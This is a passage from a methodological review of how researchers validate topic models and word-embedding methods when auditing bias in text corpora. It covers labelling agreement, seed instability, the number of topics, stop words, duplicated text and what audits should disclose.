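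Gillings and Hardie found that labelling topics by eyeballing their word lists produced incomplete or wrong labels, and that close reading was more accurate and more detailed. The labels also depended heavily on the analysts' specialist knowledge, and removing stop words changed the results drastically. Gillings and Hardie also found that a topic model is unlikely to capture differences of perspective, such as the one between welcoming churches and hostile preachers in Devinney and colleagues' LGBTQ+ corpus.

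Close reading is a good standard only if different readers reach similar conclusions. Gillings and Jaworska (2025), in *How humans and machines identify discourse topics*, tested this on ten corporate sustainability reports, two from each of five industries, totalling 98,277 words. They fitted ten topics with MALLET and had two labellers work separately with each of four methods. Two chatbots, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5, used the first method. The other six labellers were researchers who had a doctorate or were studying for one. Gillings and Jaworska then scored each pair of labels from 1 (the same or nearly the same) to 3 (quite or completely different).

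| Method | What the labellers saw | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | The ten word lists | 1.3 |
| Eyeballing | The ten word lists | 1.7 |
| Concordance | The word lists, and up to 100 lines of text around each word | 2.2 |
| Close reading | All ten reports, but no word lists | 1.8 |

The two chatbots agreed with each other most, although neither had seen a sentence of the reports. Gillings and Jaworska point out that agreement therefore doesn't show that a label is right. The researchers who saw the words in context agreed least. For a list that began with "board", "exxonmobil" and "company", one researcher chose "Environment and climate change" and the other chose "Corporate ethics". They may have disagreed partly because the concordance lines came from the whole corpus. For example, "health" was in three of the topics, but the labellers couldn't tell which topic the model had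 assigned each use to.

The score for close reading isn't strictly comparable with the others. Each of the two readers listed ten topics, and Gillings and Jaworska paired similar topics before scoring them, which makes agreement more likely. But both readers independently listed diversity as a topic, with words such as "gender" and "ethnicity". No other method found it, and none of those words appears in the model's ten word lists.

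The model seems to have mostly separated the companies from one another, because each report was a single document. Five of the word lists contain a company's name, such as "nestlé", "ikea" or "santander". A subject that many companies cover in a few paragraphs would not help to tell them apart, which may be why the model missed this one. Gillings and Jaworska suggest that dividing the reports into sections might have revealed the topic. Ten documents are too few to show how often a model misses a theme like this, but an auditor who trusted these lists would have concluded that the reports hardly mention gender or ethnicity. To catch such an omission, an auditor has to read some documents without starting from the topics.

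*The utility of topic modelling for discourse studies* reports a similar contrast for comments from patients. Its topics grouped the comments into coherent themes with mixed success, while conventional discourse analysis gave a more nuanced account that was closer to the texts.

### Clusters of words in Reddit communities

Human reading is slow, so another option is to compare a topic model with a different automatic method. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, looked for bias in online communities by using word embeddings, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They trained a separate set of embeddings on the comments from each community. To compare two groups, they took a list of words for each, such as "she" and "daughter" for women and "he" and "son" for men, and averaged the embeddings in each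 list. They then scored every other word w by its cosine similarity to the two averages, A and B:

bias(w) = cos(w, A) − cos(w, B)

A word with a similarity of 0.5 to the female average and 0.3 to the male average would score 0.2 towards women. In most of the communities, the researchers took the 300 adjectives with the highest scores for each group and sorted them into 45 clusters of similar words. A program called USAS, which assigns words to fixed categories of meaning, then labelled each cluster with the most common category among its words. The table shows the three labels that covered the most clusters for each group.

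| Community | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| /r/TheRedPill | Women: anatomy and physiology; intimate and sexual relationships; judgement of appearance | Men: power and organising; evaluation as good or bad; geographical names |
| /r/dating_advice | Women: quantities; geographical names; religion and the supernatural | Men: evaluation as good or bad; judgement of appearance; power and organising |
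| /r/atheism | Islam: geographical names; law and order; groups and affiliation | Christianity: religion and the supernatural; beginning and ending; age |

Members of The Red Pill community believe that society oppresses men, and the community's results fit that reputation. "Power and organising" ranks first for men and 61st for women, while "judgement of appearance" ranks third for women and 40th for men. In the dating community, appearance ranks higher for men, and the clusters associated with men include "pathetic" and "unreliable". On the atheism forum, the label "calm/violent/angry" is among the top five for Islam and absent for Christianity.

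This method doesn't require a list of suspected stereotypes. When Ferrer and colleagues ran three standard tests on The Red Pill, they found the expected link between men and careers and between women and family (p = 0.013), but no significant link between gender and science or the arts. None of those tests covered the community's emphasis on women's bodies. The method also avoids differences in how labellers interpret the same words, because USAS uses fixed categories. Wettig and colleagues also used fixed categories for web pages.

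However, a fixed category can describe a cluster poorly. "Anatomy and physiology" ranks fourth for Christianity on the atheism forum, but its words include "biological", "evolutionary" and "genetic", which probably come from arguments about evolution. USAS also doesn't recognise much slang. When it couldn't label a cluster, Ferrer and colleagues copied the label of the nearest one, so "interracial" got the label "intimate and sexual relationships" from a cluster containing "lesbian" and "bisexual".

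The word lists that define the groups can also create a difference. The list for Islam includes titles of rulers and clerics ("emir", "sultan", "ayatollah") and clothing ("turban", "veil"), while the list for Christianity contains many terms of doctrine, such as "trinity", "salvation" and "resurrection". Words about countries and law could therefore be closer to the Islam list even if the forum's members discussed the two religions in the same way. Rerunning the method with matched lists, such as "muslim", "mosque" and "koran" against "christian", "church" and "bible", would show how much of the result depends on the choice of words. Ferrer and colleagues call their analysis of this forum "more suggestive than conclusive".

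The method also doesn't account for how often people use a word. "Tactician" is one of the adjectives most strongly associated with men on The Red Pill, but it occurs only 29 times in 2.8 million comments. "Casual", near the top of the list for women, occurs 6,773 times. In this respect, a ranking by bias score resembles a ranking by lift.

That may help explain why word embeddings and a topic model gave different results. In embeddings trained on Google News, Ferrer and colleagues found that "clothes and personal belongings" and "judgement of appearance" ranked much higher for women than for men. Devinney and colleagues expected their topic model to show the same association in English news, but it did not. The corpora differ, but the methods also measure different things. Words about appearance could be among the most distinctively female words in the news without being common enough to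 reach the top of a topic. Both methods associated women with family, which had twice as many clusters for women as for men in Google News (38 against 19). An association found by both methods is less likely to result from the assumptions of either one.

### How often researchers check their topics

The most thorough count of how often researchers check topic models is in *Beyond standardization* (Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 789 studies published between 2004 and March 2022. Among studies that used topic models to answer a question about society, 76.7 per cent inspected the model's output, for example by judging whether the topics were plausible. Only 22.7 per cent calculated error rates against a standard, often a set of documents that people had coded, while 32.4 per cent compared the topics with something outside the model, such as real events or theory.

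The true rates are probably lower, because the review included only studies that mentioned validation. Requiring the text to contain a word beginning with "valid" reduced the search results from 8,878 studies, which were too many to code by hand, to 1,556. *A systematic review of the use of topic models for short text* found that 63.64 per cent of the studies it covered interpreted topics from the top words alone.

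The share of studies reporting error rates also fell, from about 60 per cent in 2011 to a third in 2022, while the share inspecting the output rose from under 40 per cent to almost 70 per cent. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues suggest that social scientists' growing use of the method may explain part of the shift towards qualitative checks.

Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues don't think every study should calculate error rates. They see a topic model as a tool for exploration, and they argue that a corpus has no single correct set of topics and that the right check depends on the purpose. But Pew's researchers call manual validation the only way to ensure that a topic measures what its label describes. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Pew wanted to count themes and Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues are mainly defending the use of topic models to discover them. An auditor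 needs an error rate to report that 5 per cent of a corpus is about family life, but not to decide which documents to read.

### Checking one topic

Suppose an auditor has labelled one topic "family life" in a corpus of 100,000 news articles. The auditor first sets a cut-off, for example counting an article as a match if the topic makes up at least 20 per cent of it. Suppose 5,000 articles match.

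Next, the auditor turns the label into a yes-or-no question for readers: "Is someone's family life a main subject of this article?" Written rules should cover doubtful cases, such as royal weddings and changes to child benefit.

A random sample of 100 articles would include only about five that the model had matched. The auditor therefore draws 100 at random from the 5,000 matches and 100 from the other 95,000, and shuffles them. Two people read all 200 separately, without knowing what the model decided. If the kappa between the two readers is below 0.7, the question is too vague, and the auditor has to rewrite it and draw a new sample. Otherwise the readers settle their disagreements, and the auditor compares their answers with the model's:

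| | Readers say yes | Readers say no |
|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 80 | 20 |
| Model says no | 5 | 95 |

The model and the readers agree on 175 of the 200 articles, or 87.5 per cent. Chance would produce 50 per cent, so kappa is 0.75, which seems good enough. But half the sample consists of matches, compared with a twentieth of the corpus. Each article in the first row represents 50 articles, and each in the second row represents 950:

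| | Readers would say yes | Readers would say no |
|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Model says no | 4,750 | 90,250 |

Observed agreement is now 94.3 per cent and expected agreement 87.1 per cent, which gives a kappa of only 0.55. The model finds fewer than half of the 8,750 articles on family life, and their true share of the corpus is closer to 9 per cent than 5. This estimate is rough because it depends on just five articles on family life in a sample of 100 unmatched articles. The true rate among the unmatched articles could plausibly be from 2 to 11 per cent, so the auditor should read several hundred more of them.

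The auditor can then test a keyword list on the same articles, with the same weights. If "mother", "son" and "married" work as well as the topic, the keywords are the better measure, because anyone can see why an article counted.

For an audit of gender, the readers should also note whether each article is mainly about a woman or a man. Suppose the 8,750 articles on family life are split evenly between women and men, but the model finds only 4,000 of them, 2,500 about women and 1,500 about men. Those matches would suggest that the news links women to family life far more often than it does men, when the whole difference comes from the articles the model missed.

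## What changes when the model is run again

All these checks test a single fitted model. Another run on the same articles might produce a different family topic, or none at all, because the result depends on chance and on choices the researcher made beforehand. Researchers can measure both effects by keeping the corpus fixed and changing one thing at a time.

### How two runs come to differ

LDA starts from random topic assignments and then redraws them at random. The four-document corpus used earlier to explain Gibbs sampling shows how much can depend on one draw. Once "family" has moved to topic A, all the words about the home are in A and all the words about sport are in B. Only "she" in document 4, the woman at the match, is still in doubt. Each time the sampler returns to it, it has a 78 per cent chance of being assigned to A and a 22 per cent chance of being assigned to B. If the run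 stops after a draw of A, the sport topic contains "he" but not "she", whereas after a draw of B it contains both equally often. Averaging the counts over many passes would show both possibilities.

Longer runs don't remove the larger differences. The sampler reassigns one word at a time, so it would have to pass through worse-fitting assignments to get from one grouping of the vocabulary to another. It rarely does, and usually stays near the grouping its random start led to. Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2016), in *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*, call such solutions local modes. Each fits better than anything close to it, but a better one may exist elsewhere.

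Topics can also change between runs with other methods, such as matrix factorisation, which splits a table of word counts into two smaller tables, one linking words to topics and the other linking topics to documents. It gives the same result every time only if it starts from the same point, although Shadrova describes it as deterministic. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) ran it 100 times from random starting points and found that the topics varied.

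### Matching topics between runs

To compare two runs, researchers first have to match up their topics, because topic 3 in one run may be topic 11 in the next. They score the similarity of every topic in the first run to every topic in the second, then use the scores to pair them. A common score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that two topics' word lists share by the number of distinct words across the two lists. Two ten-word lists with five words in common contain 15 distinct words, so their index is 5/15, or 0.33. Another score, rank-biased overlap, also depends on word order and gives most weight to the top of each list.

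Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, used the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Every topic gets a partner, even one with no real counterpart, so a good average can hide the loss of a topic. And if a topic about religion splits in the second run into one on Christianity and one on Islam, only one of them can be its partner. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) let one topic match several, and compared each topic with those from five other seeds to find topics that did not reappear. *TopicCheck*, by Chuang, Roberts and colleagues, presents an interactive tool for lining up topics from different runs, so people can also judge the matches themselves.

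### How much changes with the seed

The 2017 study of matrix factorisation also fitted LDA 100 times to the same *New York Times* articles, with seven topics. No two LDA runs grouped the documents in exactly the same way. The top words also varied more between runs with LDA than with matrix factorisation. The averages were 0.47 and 0.31 on a score where 0 means two runs have the same top words and 1 means they have none in common.

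In a 2022 study, Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA, fitted by Gibbs sampling, with four neural topic models on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills in the US Congress. For each set of texts, they used two vocabulary sizes and four numbers of topics, from 25 to 200, and they fitted each model ten times to each of the 16 combinations. They then measured how much the runs differed, using a distance based on rank-biased overlap. This distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with nothing in common.

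| What changed between runs | Ranking of words, LDA | Ranking of words, neural models | Ranking of documents, LDA | Ranking of documents, neural models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings such as α and β | 0.22–0.41 | 0.38–0.84 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.72–0.97 |
| Random seed only | 0.22–0.37 | 0.24–0.81 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.53–0.95 |

LDA's word lists were much more stable than the neural models' when the settings varied. The gap narrowed when only the seed varied, and one neural model then had the most stable word lists in six of the 16 combinations. LDA's topics also agreed best with existing human categories in most tests. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that LDA may still be the best available tool for analysing the content of texts, though they used only English texts and did not test BERTopic.

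The most worrying result for an audit is that LDA's rankings of documents differed far more than its rankings of words, even when only the seed changed. Auditors who read the 50 documents in which a topic is strongest, as Devinney and colleagues did, might therefore read a rather different 50 after another run, even if the word list looked much the same. Some reshuffling is harmless, because many documents have nearly equal shares of a topic. But a finding such as "38 per cent of these articles discuss abuse" needs checking against the top documents from a few other runs.

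A topic that reappears in every run can still be wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) generated 50 artificial corpora from ten known topics and fitted LDA to each one 50 times. The runs generally resembled one another more than they resembled the topics that had produced the text. The main exception was the easiest case, where the ten topics had no words in common. LDA then found the right top words but was less accurate about the full set of probabilities. If a link between a minority and crime appears in all 50 runs, an auditor can rule out an unlucky seed, but the link could still come from something the runs share, such as the cleaning, the number of topics or the loss of word order.

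### BERTopic and methods based on language models

*TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard clustering-based topic models often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. The index is 1 if two runs group the documents identically and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The paper proposes a rival method, so its authors have an interest in showing that existing methods are unstable.

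The number of documents that BERTopic leaves without a topic can also change a lot between runs. In *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, Compton (2025) ran BERTopic 1,140 times on two corpora, treating each sentence as a document. In one series of runs on the larger corpus, between 41,846 and 62,180 sentences had no topic, so at least 20,000 sentences were included in one run's topics but missing from another's. Compton also varied the settings, so the range doesn't measure chance alone. An auditor should still check whether the unassigned documents mention a group more often than the rest do, because leaving them out could make that group seem to disappear from the corpus.

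When a large language model proposes the topics, the results can also depend on the prompt and on which documents the model reads. These methods often merge topics with similar names. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026), a study of software packages, warns that this step may combine unrelated topics or change how broad topics are. Merging "Islam" with "Terrorism", for example, would create the association an auditor was looking for. Running the same prompt several times, with the documents in a different order each time, would show whether the merger was an accident.

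### Too few topics and too many

The number of topics has a more predictable effect than the seed. Suppose a corpus of local news contains 60,000 words about politics, 36,000 about football and 4,000 about the Roma minority. To keep the arithmetic simple, each article covers one subject and the subjects share no words. With three topics, each subject can have its own. With two, the model has to merge a pair, and the merger that harms the fit least is the most likely. Merging subjects of a and b words lowers the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the text, by

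loss = a log( (a + b)/a ) + b log( (a + b)/b )

| Subjects merged | Loss |
|---|---|
| Roma and football | 13,003 |
| Roma and politics | 14,963 |
| Politics and football | 63,510 |

The best choice is to merge the Roma articles with football, although they have nothing in common. If "Roma" occurs 200 times, it makes up 5 per cent of the words in its own topic but only 0.5 per cent of those in the merged one, where it would probably be too far down the word list for a reader to see. In real text, shared words such as "council" might pull the Roma articles towards politics instead, but merging the smallest subject would still reduce the model's fit the least.

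Additional topics tend to go to the large subjects first. Splitting the politics articles into two equal halves with separate vocabularies would improve the fit by 41,589, while the same split of the Roma articles would improve it by only 2,773. With enough topics, the Roma articles may split too, for example into 2,000 words about evictions and 2,000 about schools. If 150 of the 200 uses of "Roma" are in the articles about evictions, the word makes up 7.5 per cent of that topic and 2.5 per cent of the other. An auditor might then label the two topics "Roma evictions" and "Schools", and miss half of what the newspaper wrote about the Roma.

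Automatic measures give different results for the right number of topics. In Magsarjav and colleagues' artificial corpora, repeated runs usually became most alike, or stopped becoming more alike, at about ten topics, the true number. Coherence scores were often highest with fewer topics than that when the true topics overlapped, because a broad topic can have closely related top words even after it has absorbed a smaller one. Choosing the number by coherence alone could therefore hide a minority theme. In real messages from 20 internet discussion groups, the top words were most stable at about 20 topics, but coherence kept rising beyond that.

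The effect of the seed also depends on the number of topics. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) compared LDA models that differed only in their seed, and found that the seed mattered most with five topics and least with 200. In the 2022 comparison of LDA with neural models, raising the number of topics from 25 to 200 made LDA's word lists less stable from seed to seed but its rankings of documents more stable. An auditor who wants to quote top words may therefore need a different number of topics from one who wants to select documents for reading. Scores calculated from topics can also change, as Ousidhoum and colleagues' B1 did for the French tweets.

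### Stop words and copied text

Standard stop-word lists, such as the English one in the Python library NLTK, include "he" and "she". Removing stop words drastically changed Gillings and Hardie's topics, but it does not always harm an audit of gender.

In the four-document corpus, leaving the pronouns in let "she" pull the document about the woman at the match towards the home topic. Without them, "home" and "family" occur only with each other, as do "goal" and "match", so the model separates the two subjects cleanly. The auditor can then count the pronouns in the original text of each topic's documents and get the correct result, which is "she" twice in the home documents, and "she" once and "he" once in the sport documents. Dahllöf and Berglund took a similar approach to Swedish fiction. Deleting pronouns does harm when the auditor expects to find them in the word lists or needs them as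 seed words.

Copied text can have an even larger effect. Suppose the name of a small community appears in 20 different stories about its school and in one report of a robbery that appears on 40 websites. The robbery accounts for 40 of the 60 documents that mention the community, or 67 per cent. After the auditor deletes the duplicates, it accounts for one in 21, or 5 per cent. A model fitted to the raw text could easily produce a topic that links the community with robbery, and the auditor would not find the cause by changing the seed.

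Whether to delete the copies depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor who wants to know what journalists write about the community should count the robbery report once. To find out what a language model learns from, the auditor should keep as many copies as the developer did.

### Groups that make up a small part of the corpus

Merging subjects worsens the model's fit least when a subject is small, so small groups might receive fewer topics than their share of the text. Reif (2018), in *Topic Models on Biased Corpora*, a master's thesis at the University of Koblenz, tested this by changing the size of a group while keeping the subjects the same. Reif paired English Wikipedia articles with their German versions and took one article from each of 20,000 pairs. The mixtures ran from 10 per cent English and 90 per cent German to the reverse, in steps of ten percentage points. Reif repeated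 the experiment with 50 selections of articles and fitted models with 64, 128 and 256 topics. Reif counted a topic as English or German if its text had a probability above 90 per cent of belonging to that language. The table shows the results for 128 topics.

| English documents | English topics | German topics | Shared topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 3% | About 83% | The rest |
| 50% | 20–25% | 20–25% | About 51% |
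| 90% | About 80% | About 3% | The rest |

Both languages had fewer topics of their own than their share of the documents would warrant, and the shortfall was largest for a language with a small share. A language had 40 to 50 per cent of its proportional number of topics when it made up half the documents, but only about 30 per cent when it made up a tenth.

The 90 per cent rule exaggerates this pattern. In an even mixture, a topic counts as English if English documents use it more than nine times as heavily as German ones. When only a tenth of the documents are English, that threshold rises to 81 times, while a topic counts as German if German documents use it even slightly more than English ones. Giving the two languages equal weight before applying the rule would show how much of the shortfall remains.

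Reif found no such shortfall for political groups. Two further corpora contained pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning news articles about the same events, 10,000 pairs from British sources in one and 4,000 from American sources in the other. In mixtures from 20/80 to 80/20, the two sides shared almost all the topics, so there were too few left-wing or right-wing topics to compare with each side's share of the corpus. At 10/90 and 90/10 the larger side had topics of its own, but Reif attributes this to the 90 per cent rule, which would give the larger side about half the topics by chance. News outlets normally choose which events to cover, so pairing articles by event also removed one difference between the two sides.

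This is a single thesis, and it used a form of variational inference rather than Gibbs sampling. Hoyle and colleagues (2022) mention anecdotal evidence that variational methods produce worse topics, so a Gibbs sampler might separate the languages better. Most audits also deal with groups that differ less than English and German speakers do, but perhaps more than two newspapers reporting the same event. A test with two dialects, or with articles about two religions, would be more useful to an auditor.

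### Several views of one corpus

If a corpus has no single correct set of topics, as Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues argue, then different runs may simply offer different views of it. A second view can help, as it did in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of what education communities on Reddit say about AI. BERTopic found a separate group of posts about the LLM, a law degree that shares its abbreviation with "large language model". LDA had grouped these posts with other discussion of degrees.

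Running the model several times is useful when an auditor is looking for leads. A topic that appears in only one run out of 20 can point to documents that nobody would otherwise have read. Once people have read those documents and used keywords to count how often the theme appears, the finding no longer depends on that run.

Running the model many times can mislead an auditor who treats the topic itself as evidence. Suppose that 5 per cent of runs produce an accidental topic joining a religion to violence. An auditor who tries 20 seeds has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Combining ten seeds with five numbers of topics and two stop-word lists gives 100 models, and the chance rises above 99 per cent if the accidents are independent. An auditor with the confirmation bias that Shadrova warns of could then choose a model that contains the topic.

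A rule fixed in advance prevents this. *Narrative Shift Detection* (2025) uses LDAPrototype, which fits many LDA models and selects the one most similar, on average, to all the others. Hoyle and colleagues instead combined ten runs by clustering similar topics and averaging each cluster. The combined topics agreed with human categories better than the median single run in 97 per cent of comparisons, and better than the worst run in all of them. Both methods favour recurring topics, so they may drop a small group's topic if it appears in only a few runs. An auditor can list such topics separately, as leads to check by reading.

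### What an audit should disclose

*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* sets a good example by reporting the topics from seed 42 and showing in an appendix what happened with other seeds. Corresponding topics had an average Jaccard index of about 0.34, so they shared about half their top words if the lists were the same length. The published run also scored 1.7 standard deviations above the average on the study's quality measure. According to the appendix, readers should therefore treat the names of the themes as specific to that run.

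Many studies omit much more basic information. Of 50 applied papers that Hoyle and colleagues sampled in 2022, only 27 named the exact LDA software they used. Auditors should report the software, its version, the fitting method, the settings and the seed. If a language model proposed the topics, they should also give the model's version and the prompt. They should publish the stop-word list, explain how they treated duplicates and list every number of topics they tried.

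Publishing the seed lets other people repeat a run, but it doesn't show whether a different seed would have led to the same conclusion. Auditors should therefore report how many runs they made, how they chose among them and how often each important topic reappeared. They should also give the size of each group in the corpus and the number of documents left without a topic. "The family topic appeared in 18 of 20 runs and made up 1.4 to 2.7 per cent of the corpus" is much more informative than "2 per cent of the corpus is about family".
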